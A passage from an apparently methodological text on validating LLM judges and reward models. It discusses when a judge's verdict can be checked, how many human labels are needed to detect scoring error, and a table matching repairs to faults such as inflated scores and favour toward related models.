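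A circle is correctable if the candidate could have failed the test. Otherwise, passing is no evidence of the candidate's quality. Mercury thermometers, for example, failed Regnault's test. An LLM judge can fail when a researcher swaps the order of two answers or compares its verdicts with new human labels. But a gold reward model can't fail when its own scores define the best result, and a judge can't lose points against an answer key it wrote.

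A useful test must not only be possible to fail, but also fail bad candidates more often than good ones, and more labels make it more reliable. In the example of system X, the judge's score was 16 points too low. With 500 labels, the estimate of that error has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a team would almost certainly notice the error. With 15 labels, the standard error is 10.8 points, and a team could easily attribute the error to chance.

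Human validation gives researchers a reason to trust one imperfect standard more than another, and a way to find out when they were wrong. It only partly answers the sceptic, because human judgments also need justification and people may share a mistake with the models they check. Researchers therefore need to repeat the validation as systems change, and to keep some judges out of training.

### Which repair removes which fault

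In the table, "exposes" means that a repair can reveal a fault without correcting it.

| Repair | Inflated score | Inherited errors | Reference first by construction | Favour to relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify on new items | Removes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Leave the reference out | No effect | No effect | Removes | Only if relatives go too |
| Rotate the reference | No effect | Exposes errors not shared | Exposes | Exposes |
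| Use a panel | No effect | Reduces errors not shared | Reduces | Reduces |
| Correct each judge's leniency | No effect | Removes uniform leniency only | No effect | No effect |
| Correct each system's score with true labels | Removes, if the labels are new | Removes on average | Removes | Removes on average |
| Screen judges without labels | No effect | Exposes some | No effect | Exposes large effects |
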